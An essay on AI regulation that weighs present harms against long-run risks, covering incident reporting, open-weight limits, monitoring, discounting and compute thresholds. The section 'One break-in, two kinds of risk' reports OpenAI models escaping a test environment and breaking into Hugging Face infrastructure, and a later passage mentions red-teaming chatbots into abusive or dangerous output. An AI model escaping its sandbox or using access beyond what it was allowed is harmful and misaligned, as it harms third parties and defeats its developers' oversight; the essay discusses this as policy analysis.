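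AI could do lasting damage without causing a collapse. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* suggests that biased algorithms, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in much more extreme inequality than today's. This might start with a hiring tool that favours men. Employers who use it hire more men, and the vendor trains the next version on those decisions. Fixing the tool now helps today's applicants and keeps the bias out of later versions.

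Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social harms have existential implications. Her argument gives longtermists a good reason to fight political deepfakes, which erode public trust, but little reason to help a woman whose ex-boyfriend made a sexual deepfake of her. People who support victims only because their injuries might contribute to a collapse will lose interest if they find an easier way to prevent that collapse.

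### Harms that weaken the response to other dangers

AI could also make a catastrophe more likely without causing one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, call this an existential risk factor, Toby Ord's term. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could push governments to build or use deadlier weapons. The paper's diagram traces paths from the AI of 2022 to existential dangers, most of which don't require human-level AI.

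| Where the path starts | What happens next | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry between states | An AI arms race, in which developers skip safety work and governments neglect other dangers | The risk from AGI with harmful goals, and the response to every other danger |
| Rivalry between states | A war between great powers | The risk from nuclear and biological weapons |
| Social media that runs on AI | People believe false claims and act on them | Pandemics, climate change and political decisions |
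| Malicious use of AI | Someone designs a pathogen or spreads disinformation | Biological risk, and the harm from social media |
| Companies' power over governments | Lobbying and fights over regulation | Political decisions |
| AI surveillance | Governments gain more control over citizens | The risk of a permanent repressive regime |
| Training large models | Carbon emissions | Climate change |

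Cyberattacks appear in the diagram only as a cause of tension between states.

The path from social media to pandemics is the easiest to illustrate with numbers. Suppose each person with a deadly virus would infect four others if nobody were immune, and a vaccine protects everyone who takes it. If 80% take it, each patient infects 0.8 others on average, and new cases per round of infection fall from 100 to about 11 after ten rounds. If false claims on social media cut the share to 65%, each patient infects 1.4 others, and new cases per round grow from 100 to about 2,900. Better recommendation algorithms that prevented this drop in vaccination would have let the outbreak die out.

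Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how strong any path is. By counting connections, they tentatively conclude that rivalry between states matters most, since it affects five of their six dangers, and that surveillance matters less, since it affects only one. They call these conclusions highly uncertain, and the number of connections is a poor guide to importance. Their evidence for the carbon path includes a language model whose training emitted 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is trivial next to the tens of billions of tonnes the world emits each year. Newer models use far more energy, but a single path to permanent dictatorship could still matter more than the carbon path.

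A funder who followed the diagram would pay for work against disinformation and surveillance, which many critics of extinction talk would welcome. But the diagram has no path from biased hiring or wage theft, and campaigners against present harms don't usually work on its most connected part, rivalry between states.

### One break-in, two kinds of risk

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* calls this the most prominent of several such incidents in a few months.

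The break-in was a present harm to Hugging Face, as any break-in would be. It was also a warning to people who fear loss of control, because AI agents had got past limits that their developers set. Both would want the same records of what the agents could reach, what they did, how long it took anyone to notice, and what stopped them.

OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events. But OpenAI's disclosure doesn't prove that European law required it, and another company might not disclose a similar incident.

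Few governments have a reliable system for collecting these reports. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The report's definition of an AI incident covers injuries, disruption to critical infrastructure, violations of rights and loss of property, so it includes both a discriminatory rejection and a break-in. But it requires actual harm, so an agent that escaped its test environment and then did nothing would be only a near miss. People worried about loss of control especially want to know about near misses, so a reporting law has to mention them explicitly if it is to serve both these people and those concerned with present harms.

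Other legal tools also have two uses, up to a point.

| Tool | For a biased hiring tool | For agents that break into other systems | Where the overlap ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Employers learn that a product is biased | Developers learn which safeguards failed | Bias may show up only across thousands of applicants, with no single incident to report |
| Outside audits | Auditors compare scores for equally qualified men and women | Auditors tempt agents to break their limits | The tests need different expertise |
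| Transparency duties | Applicants learn that software ranked them | The public learns how a developer tests its agents | A report on agents doesn't help a rejected applicant |
| Liability | Rejected applicants sue for lost pay | Hacked organisations sue for the cost of repairs | Nobody can collect damages after extinction |

*The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, by the American law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), uses red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as its main example of work that helps with both present and long-run risks. A tester who gets a chatbot to produce racist abuse also learns how easily the chatbot can be manipulated, and can try the same trick to extract dangerous information.

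Work on present and long-run risks overlaps least on liability, which deters small harms better than enormous ones. If a company with $100 billion causes $10 trillion of damage, it can pay for at most 1% of it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. This is an argument for checking models before release as well as suing afterwards. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) recommend this combination in their law review article *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

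### Regulators who learn on smaller problems

Tokson and colleagues also argue that rules on present harms lay the groundwork for later ones, because legislators can amend an existing law more easily than write a new one. Similarly, expanding a regulator's existing staff and powers could be easier than creating a new regulator.

Regulating present harms can prepare an agency to handle later risks. For example, an agency that checks hiring software might go to court over a vendor's refusal to hand over its records, and win. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network three years later, the agency would already have a ruling that lets it demand a company's records and staff who know how to read them, while a new agency would spend its first year hiring.

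Experience with present harms could plausibly help regulators handle long-run risks, but it might not transfer well. Someone good at finding bias in hiring data may know little about computer security, and an agency that deals with the same companies for years can become too friendly with them. Politicians also decide what an agency may work on. Britain's AI Security Institute began with frontier models and later took on fraud and child sexual abuse, which shows that expertise can spread from long-run risks to present harms. But the government told it not to focus on bias, so job applicants gained little from what it had learned.

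### Agreeing on a policy but not on the reasons

People have been trying to reconcile the two camps for years. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum proposed that instead of dividing over near-term and long-term AI, researchers distinguish between developing AI out of intellectual interest and developing it for the benefit of society. He favoured putting society first, and thought people who did could work on near-term and long-term AI at the same time.

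Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that anyone concerned about the distant future should care about the policies and collaborations people set up for today's AI, because these could greatly affect how things go with more powerful systems. They added that people working on privacy or bias could use long-term forecasts and contingency plans.

As a compromise, the University of Cambridge page recommends studying effects that AI might have in 5 to 15 years, which would be close enough to predict from current research but far enough away to change. This was attractive when human-level AI seemed distant, but it appeals less to forecasters such as Lifland and his colleagues, who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

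Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that people can support the same policy without agreeing on why. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorised agreement. For instance, the governments that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights but not on what justifies them. Stix and Maas recommend the approach when a practical problem is urgent and people are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon.

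One person might support a law against AI disinformation to protect the next election, and another because a society that can't agree on basic facts will handle advanced AI badly. Other policies suggested as common ground are rules on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and limits on the use of AI to control what people see and believe. A longtermist might support those limits for fear that one generation will impose its values on all later ones.

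Stix and Maas offer suggestive but thin historical evidence that unity helps researchers influence policy. They credit a group of American scientists, who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and stuck to concrete goals, with preparing the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such defences. But the American and Soviet governments had other reasons to sign a treaty, so it's hard to know how much the scientists' unity contributed. Stix and Maas also think nanotechnology researchers wasted a chance to influence policy in the early 2000s by quarrelling in public, which gave people a caricature of the field.

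Stix and Maas acknowledge that agreements between the two camps have drawbacks. An early deal on one policy could cut short a discussion that would have led both camps to a better one. The camps might also agree only on something vague, such as that developers should be responsible, without committing anyone to anything. And an agreement can break down when circumstances change. Suppose both camps support a law on incident reports, and companies then ask to keep the reports confidential so that hackers can't learn from them. People who mainly want regulators to have early warnings could accept this, but people who want victims to know what happened would lose their reason for supporting the law.

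Tokson and colleagues are more optimistic about the politics. They expect worries about different AI risks to grow together, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines, and they think fear of catastrophe can win over legislators who care little about discrimination. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, are more worried about the dispute itself. They warn that people will struggle to manage AI risks without discussing them properly, and recommend keeping judgements about particular risks separate from the politics of risk.

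In several areas of policy, a rule that helps with one kind of AI risk can leave people more exposed to another. Tokson and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they say there is little reason to think that dealing with one category of risk will impede work on others.

### Rules that cover only the largest models

A law that applies only above a compute threshold spares small companies and concentrates on the models most likely to have new and dangerous abilities. But it doesn't help an applicant rejected by a small, cheap model, and Governor Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047. Such a law can also miss long-run risks, for example if a small biology model turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

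The World Internet Conference's report defines frontier AI by what a model can do, in general or in a specialised field, and sets no computation threshold. This definition would cover a dangerous biology model, but it is harder to enforce than a threshold because a developer may not know what a model can do until after training and testing it.

A better solution is to have two sets of rules. Developers of the most capable models would have to test them for dangerous abilities, and anyone who used AI of any size for hiring, lending or policing would have to check it for bias. The EU's AI Act has roughly this structure, which shows that legislators can write such a law. Companies that have to follow both sets would lose out, and they may lobby to weaken whichever set costs them more. Of the two sets, European legislators postponed the one that covers hiring.

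### Limits on openly released models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private and try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. Limits on these releases could therefore protect people from sexual deepfakes as well as engineered viruses. Tokson and colleagues say that regulating present harms might deter open-source development, which is hard to regulate, and they seem to see this as a benefit.

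But limits would hurt researchers who look for bias by examining a model's inner workings, and small firms that can't afford to build their own models. They would also give more power to the few companies that control the best models. Many critics already object to the power these companies have, and in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario the concentration of AI among a handful of firms helps destabilise the economy. People who care about present harms could reasonably take either side of this dispute, and so could people who fear catastrophe.

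One compromise is to test each powerful model before release, let the developer publish it if the tests find no dangerous abilities, and give outside researchers secure access to the models that fail. This would preserve most open models. But someone could later train a published model to do things that the tests didn't find. A company might also refuse access to researchers who had criticised it, unless a regulator chose the researchers.

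The compromise wouldn't do much about deepfakes either. No test for catastrophic abilities would flag a small image generator, so legislators would still need laws against making sexual deepfakes and against services that offer them.

### Monitoring that costs privacy

A company has to examine all its users' conversations to find the rare person who is using its chatbot to design a virus. Suppose it has 100 million users, of whom 100 are trying to build a biological weapon. A very good filter flags 99% of these people and only 0.1% of the others. It flags 99 dangerous users and about 100,000 innocent ones, such as biology students and novelists, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous.

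The filter helps protect everyone a pathogen might kill, and it might also protect people from fraud if it looks for scams. Innocent users lose privacy, and lose more if the company gives their names to the police. Kasirzadeh points out that people censor themselves even when they only believe someone may be watching. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI surveillance also makes a permanent repressive regime more likely. If so, monitoring could reduce one existential risk while increasing another.

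The least intrusive option is for the software to refuse a dangerous request without recording who made it. This protects privacy well, but nobody would notice a person who tried ten companies until one answered. A company could instead keep records only of repeated attempts, delete them after a short time, and require a warrant before sharing them. This would still expose some innocent people, but far fewer than recording every dangerous request would.

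Governments can also monitor data centres and large training runs, which reveals very little about private individuals. This monitoring would help against a reckless developer, but not against a fraudster or terrorist who uses an existing model.

### Too few experts

A regulator's engineers can't test two products at once. An agency with ten engineers, each working 200 days a year, would have 2,000 working days. If checking a hiring tool takes 20 of those days and testing a frontier model takes 400, the agency could check 100 hiring tools a year or test five frontier models. Each frontier test adds some safety but leaves 20 hiring tools unchecked, and any that treat applicants unfairly can continue to do so.

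Many governments may face this choice. The World Internet Conference found that most of the 24 countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical safety and evaluation.

The agency could charge frontier developers for their own tests and use the money to hire more engineers. This would serve both groups unless AI companies outbid the government for nearly all the available engineers. In that case, the fees won't help much and the agency will still have to choose between the two groups.

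Dividing the work among regulators might help more. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators in each sector watch for harms in their own fields and share what they find, while a central body oversees the most advanced AI. An employment regulator could then oversee hiring tools with a staff of lawyers and statisticians, who are less needed for frontier testing. Some research also helps with both present and long-run risks. She notes that work on making models interpretable began with social risks and has developed into ways of studying a model's internal workings, which may help with existential risks.

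### Trading one protection for another

Protections can also conflict because politicians trade one for another, even when the rules themselves are compatible. For example, the first draft from Obernolte and Trahan offered audits of frontier developers in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. People who fear extinction might have gained from the deal, and companies would have had fewer sets of rules to follow. But consumers and workers in states with strong laws could have lost protections they already had.

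States would have a lot to lose. The AI Journal's *When it comes to AI, we need to stop regulating tools* (2026) reports that state legislators had already introduced 1,500 AI-related bills that year. Most such bills fail, but many would pass.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the media describe bills on deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI alike as "AI legislation". This vagueness makes it easier for legislators to agree to bad trades. For example, a legislator might vote for a federal clause suspending "state AI laws" in exchange for safety audits, without realising that the clause could cancel a ban on sexual deepfakes as well as a rule on frontier models.

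Congress could avoid this by overriding only state laws on the same subject as the federal one, or by making the federal law a minimum, as Trahan later proposed. Workers and consumers would then keep their protections. But companies would lose most of what they wanted from the deal, and their allies in Congress might stop supporting the audits.

The two camps could also agree in advance to reject any deal that suspends protections the other camp depends on. Such an agreement would be concrete enough to satisfy Stix and Maas, since each camp could sign it for its own reasons. It would be hardest to keep if Congress offered one camp nearly everything it wanted.

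## How regulators weigh harms decades away

An agency that has to choose between checking hiring tools and testing frontier models may be comparing harms that fall decades apart. Economists compare such harms by discounting, which converts a future cost or benefit into its present value, the amount that would matter equally if it came today:

present value = damage / (1 + r)^t

Here t is the number of years until the damage and r is the discount rate. At a rate of 3% after inflation, an analyst divides the damage by 1.03 for each year until it occurs. One reason to discount is that money can earn a return. If a government invested $228 billion at 3% a year, it would have $1 trillion in 50 years, enough to pay for that much damage then.

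| Years until $1 trillion of damage | Present value at 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $906 billion | $863 billion | $713 billion |
| 20 | $673 billion | $554 billion | $258 billion |
| 50 | $372 billion | $228 billion | $34 billion |
| 100 | $138 billion | $52 billion | $1 billion |

Suppose a safety rule would cost companies $2 billion now and lower the chance of $1 trillion in damage by one percentage point. If the damage is 50 years away, the rule's benefit is worth $3.7 billion today at a 2% discount rate and $2.3 billion at 3%, but only $340 million at 7%, so whether the benefit exceeds the cost depends on the rate. If the damage is five years away, its present value is about 86% of the full amount at 3%, and the rule's benefit is worth at least $7 billion at any of the three rates.

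People who expect dangerous AI within a few years have little reason to argue about discounting. Shulman and Thornley could use a 7% discount rate and still justify their package, because its benefits came within ten years. Even if the damage came in 2050, the median expert's date for AGI, a $1 trillion loss would be valued today at $492 billion at a 3% rate and $197 billion at 7%. The first figure is about 2.5 times the second, but estimates of the probability of disaster differ by much more.

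### What goes into the rate

Many governments and economists think about the rate with a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician who wrote about saving in 1928:

r = δ + μg

Pure time preference, δ, is how much less we value a benefit for each year it is delayed, just because it comes later. The other part of the discount rate reflects the expectation that people will be richer. It depends on g, the growth in consumption per person, and μ, which measures how fast extra income loses value as people get richer. When μ is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. At that value, if consumption per person grows by 2% a year, people in 50 years will be about 2.7 times as rich as we are, and an extra pound will be worth about 37% as much to them as to us.

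HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) gives the values behind the 3.5% rate that British officials used until October 2026. Pure time preference was 0.5%, growth was 2% and μ was 1. The Treasury then added 1 percentage point, mainly for catastrophes that officials don't normally include when they assess a project.

The growth term can give strange results for AI. If AI raised incomes by 10% a year, the formula would produce a discount rate above 10%, and $1 trillion of damage in 50 years would count as only about $7 billion today. This makes some sense for damaged buildings, which much richer people could replace, but a death is just as bad when the survivors are rich. British officials have therefore left out the growth term for health and lives, discounting them at 1.5%. If an AI disaster left people poorer than we are, growth would be negative, and each pound of help would be worth more to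 them than to us.

The ethical dispute is mostly about δ, the rate at which well-being is discounted simply because it comes later. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. The economist Nicholas Stern reached a similar conclusion in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, at least for cases where future people would suffer large and irreversible losses. Defenders of a positive δ reply that most people prefer benefits sooner, and that a democratic government should respect this preference. They also worry that a δ of zero could require people alive today to give up an enormous share of their income, because there are so many future people to consider.

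The appeal to people's preferences is weaker than it seems. Someone who spends her savings at 30 has less herself when she is older, but a government that discounts the year 2100 shifts the burden to other people, most of whom can't vote yet. The worry about excessive sacrifice is more serious, though a higher μ also limits how much the living must give up for richer descendants.

For harms a few decades away, δ matters less than one might expect from the debate about it. An annual rate of 0.5% takes about 22% off the value of something 50 years from now. Over 10,000 years, the same rate makes one life today count as much as about 5 × 10²¹ lives then, and over a million years it would outweigh even Bostrom's largest estimates. The cosmic-scale framing therefore needs δ to be zero or eventually fall to zero. Since 2018, HM Treasury has limited present-value calculations in British cost-benefit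 analysis to 125 years, which excludes the cosmic future whatever the value of δ.

Until October 2026 the Treasury also asked officials to repeat their calculations with δ at zero for projects lasting more than 50 years. With that change, £1 trillion in 50 years counted as £248 billion instead of £197 billion. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), which the Treasury commissioned, recommended dropping this test. It recommended keeping δ at 0.5%, while acknowledging that some moral views support zero and that good evidence of the public's preferences is scarce. For projects that affect several generations, it recommended publishing the undiscounted costs and benefits over time so that people can debate fairness separately, which seems better than trying to settle the whole moral question through the value of δ.

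### Why some rates fall over time

Britain began using lower discount rates for more distant years in 2003, and many other governments followed. The main reason is uncertainty about the right rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 1% or 5% over the next century. In 100 years, $1 trillion of damage is worth $370 billion today at the first rate and about $8 billion at the second, for an average of $189 billion. A single rate of about 1.7% gives the same value, below the 3% average of the two rates. Over ten years, the equivalent rate is about 2.8%. It falls as the horizon lengthens because the high-rate case contributes less to the average.

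Freeman and Groom tested this argument on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary booms and slumps were too small and brief to justify much of a decline in the risk-free rate. The decline came from the possibility that growth will settle at a persistently lower level, which many of the people they surveyed expect. Freeman and Groom concluded that the rate should fall by 0.75 percentage points over a century, somewhat less than under the old British schedule.

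They also recommended a much lower discount rate for what they call social insurance, meaning projects that pay off most when society is in deep trouble. Their examples are preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks.

| | British rate until October 2026 | Recommended standard rate | Recommended rate for social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
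| Years 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Years 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Present value of £1 trillion in 50 years | £197 billion | £251 billion | £524 billion |

Using the lower social insurance discount rate instead of the standard rate roughly doubles the value placed on preventing damage 50 years away. There is a strong case for applying the lower rate to a rule that kept people from using AI to make a pathogen, since it would serve much the same purpose as preparing for a pandemic. The case is less clear for rules against loss of control of AI, because the danger might come during an economic boom caused by AI. Under the recommendations, officials would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate in either case.

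The government lowered the headline rate to 3% in its October 2026 budget and promised to review it every five years. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. HM Treasury also updated *The Green Book* (2013) that month. Departments must follow it when they propose significant public spending, and the Treasury says they should also use it to assess regulations, so the new rate affects how officials would weigh a British law on AI.

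### American rates change with the president

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing proposed regulations. The 2003 version used two discount rates for future costs and benefits: 3%, based on how people trade present for future consumption, and 7%, based on the return on private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a default rate of 2%.

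According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB made this cut by applying almost the same method as in 2003 to newer data, which gave a default rate of 2% instead of 3%. The cut didn't require a new view about future generations. Dropping the 7% rate mattered more for distant harms. It multiplied the lowest official value of damage 50 years away by about 11, whereas going from 3% to 2% raises the value by about 60%.

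Accounts differ on how far experts supported OMB's proposed revision of Circular A-4. *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, from the environmental advocacy group EDGI, claims that the 2% discount rate has wide support among economists and philosophers. But *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) argues that most of the nine reviewers thought fundamental parts of the changes, including those to the discount rate, were ill-advised. Both claims could be true, since someone can favour a rate near 2% and still object to how OMB proposed to revise its guidance.

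The new version had little time to influence regulation. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025. OMB rescinded it the next month on President Trump's orders and brought back the 2003 version. In April the OMB director, Russell Vought, also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on federal programmes, which sets a standard discount rate of 7% (*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, 2025).

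An American agency that wanted to prevent an AI disaster in the 2070s would therefore have a harder case to make than it would have had in 2024. So far this has probably had little effect on AI law, because the circulars don't bind Congress or states such as California, which passed SB 53 without having to discount future costs or benefits.

### Acting before the effects are known

Present values can also mislead when a mistake is permanent. In a passage mainly about the environment, Freeman and Groom recommend handling extinction and other irreversible outcomes with "real options" methods, which put a value on keeping a choice open.

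Suppose that releasing an open-weight model would bring $20 billion of benefits but has a 10% chance of causing $150 billion of irreversible damage. Releasing it now would gain $5 billion on average. A year of testing would use up $2 billion of the benefits but show for certain whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then release it only if it were safe, which gives a 90% chance of gaining $18 billion, or $16.2 billion on average. Real tests are less reliable, and a rival might release a similar model in the meantime, so the value of waiting would be lower in practice.

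Waiting is useful only if people can still act on what they learn. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, argued that they often can't, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

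Leaded petrol is an imperfect example of ignorance delaying regulation. American companies began selling it in 1923, and the United States started to phase it out only in the 1970s, after carmakers and refineries had relied on it for decades. Ignorance explains only part of the delay, because doctors had warned about lead as early as 1925. The industry disputed the warnings, and officials let sales continue.

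The two camps in the AI dispute worry about technologies at different stages of the dilemma. Regulators can measure bias in hiring software because employers already use it, but thousands of firms would have to change what they do. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a government could influence the design of the next generation fairly easily, but nobody can measure how likely those models are to escape human control. Critics can reasonably ask for better evidence before regulators act on loss of control, but regulators may not have that evidence until acting has become much harder.

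A lower discount rate doesn't help an early regulator, who lacks the estimate of damage that the calculation starts from. Fast progress makes Collingridge's dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first signs of harm and widespread dependence. The EU's rules on hiring software will take more than six years to get from proposal to enforcement, even if legislators don't postpone them again. If some of the shorter forecasts for AI progress are right, several generations of frontier models could be released and replaced in that time. Collingridge advised worrying less about predicting harms and more about keeping decisions easy to reverse.

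### Costs now, benefits after the next election

Regulators also need politicians to approve the costs. A minister who imposes an expensive rule on companies this year will face their complaints before the next election. If the rule prevents a disaster in 20 years, she will be out of office, and nobody will be able to show that the disaster would have happened without the rule.

There is evidence that voters encourage governments to neglect prevention. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties between 1988 and 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Voters may not have noticed the preparedness spending, since families remember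 a relief cheque better than a stronger flood wall upstream.

Voters may oppose policies with distant benefits more from distrust than from impatience. In a survey experiment published in 2012, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews asked Americans about reforms to Social Security, the public pension system, and varied how soon the benefits would arrive. Support fell when the benefits came later, largely because people doubted the benefits would ever arrive. If the same is true of AI, voters might more readily accept the cost of a safety agency they trusted to do its job.

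Governments do sometimes impose costs for the sake of the distant future. Jacobs tried to explain when in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), a study of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. He argued that three conditions have to hold:

- Leaders feel safe enough electorally to risk annoying voters.
- They believe the policy will bring large benefits in the long run.
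- They can overcome opposition from the groups that would have to pay.

Canada's pension reform of the late 1990s is one of his cases. The federal and provincial governments agreed to raise contributions from under 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, mostly to build a fund for later retirees. The increase was less politically risky for the governing Liberals because the opposition was divided.

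AI safety rules do fairly well on the first condition, since in Politico's September poll more Americans wanted to pause AI development than to continue it unabated. The second is a bigger obstacle because experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all, whereas actuaries could tell Canadian ministers roughly when the pension system would run short of money. On the third, the companies that would pay for frontier rules are few but very rich, and some of their leaders have spent tens of millions of dollars on elections.

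Forecasts of a near-term disaster change a politician's incentives more than any revision of the discount rate would, because a minister who expects a disaster before the next election has a selfish reason to prevent it. Rules on present harms don't always give politicians such an incentive, even though their benefits come sooner. Employers would notice the cost of bias checks at once, but a woman who got an interview because an employer's software had passed one would probably never know, so it wouldn't influence her vote.

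## AI rules written to be revised

Collingridge advised keeping decisions easy to reverse. To do this with a law, legislators have to settle in advance what would prompt a change and who could make it. AI laws, proposals and company policies do this in five main ways.

| Device | What triggers a change | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power | A figure or list looks out of date | A regulator, unless legislators object | The regulator keeps putting it off |
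| Review clause | A date | A regulator reports, then legislators decide | The report is late, or nobody acts on it |
| Sunset clause | A date on which the rule ends | Legislators, who must vote to keep it | A useful rule lapses, or legislators renew a bad one out of habit |
| Capability trigger | A test result | Whoever runs the test | The test misses a dangerous ability |
| Safety case | A developer wants to go ahead | Whoever judges the developer's argument | The argument turns into paperwork |

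### How a compute threshold ages

Three laws on frontier AI use compute thresholds. These thresholds need revising sooner than most rules because they are fixed numbers, while the technology keeps getting more efficient.

| Law | Operations used in training | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |
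| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, with heavier duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10²⁶, with a similar revenue test | The legislature |

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The legislature can ignore the advice. New York's law creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but the statute sets the figure.

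Suppose training a model to reach some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, and better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. After t years, reaching the same ability takes 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ operations. That falls to 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10, so t = ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the same drop takes about 1.3 years.

At the faster rate, an ability that needed 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 will need 10²⁵ around January 2027, the month New York's law takes effect. A developer could then reach that ability with a tenth of the computation at which either law starts to apply.

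| Years from now | Operations needed at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

Nobody knows the true rate well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and co-authors, December 2025) put many different tests on one scale to estimate how fast efficiency grows. Its estimates were higher than those of earlier studies, with wide uncertainty. That uncertainty makes it hard to write a formula that lowers the threshold automatically, much as some tax bands rise with inflation. If the formula assumed that efficiency tripled each year but it actually grew sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

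Efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but growing spending on training is a reason to raise it, because a fixed threshold covers more models each year, including many well behind the best. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. It should fall as training gets cheaper if it is meant to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but rise if it is meant to catch only the leading models of the day. The AI Act doesn't make clear which is intended. Article 51(3), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, allows changes "for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art" and gives algorithmic improvements as an example of what might require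 them. A regulator could cite that wording to support either raising or lowering the threshold.

The figure counts only the computation used in training, a further weakness that adjusting it would not fix. A model can also do better on hard problems if its user pays for it to work longer on each one.

### The Commission's unused power

The Commission can change the EU's figure through a delegated act, a way of altering details of a law without passing a new one. The Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments vote, then have three months to object under Article 97, which the Omnibus partly rewrote in July 2026. Either can extend that period by another three months. This is much quicker than the ordinary legislative process, which took more than three years for the AI Act.

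Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt" such acts "when necessary", which the law firm Pinsent Masons describes as a statutory duty. But the duty has no deadline, so it is hard to show that the Commission has failed to carry it out.

The Commission has so far mostly discussed updating the threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that in July 2025 it planned to brief governments on an update that September. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has warned of extinction, also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the classification. An internal note from early 2026 listed the threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to *EU Commission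 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). By April the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and in September the threshold in the Act was still 10²⁵.

The delay is less dangerous because the threshold does not decide every case. Under Article 52, the Commission can apply the stricter duties to a general-purpose model below the threshold, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. But staff must examine one model at a time in both procedures, and if dozens of developers contest their classification at once, officials will have less time to look for dangerous models below the threshold. A specialised biology model could fall outside these provisions altogether, because they cover only general-purpose models.

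The Commission's power to make these changes lasts five years from August 2024 and is then "tacitly extended for periods of an identical duration" unless the Parliament or the Council objects, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Either can revoke the power at any time.

### Reviews with a date

The lists that protect people from present harms have a stricter timetable than the compute threshold. The European Commission's *Article 112* sets out the reviews the Act requires:

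- every year: the banned practices and the list of high-risk uses, such as hiring
- by August 2028, then every four years: whether to add new areas to the high-risk list, and how well supervision works
- by August 2029, then every four years: the Act as a whole
- by August 2031: enforcement

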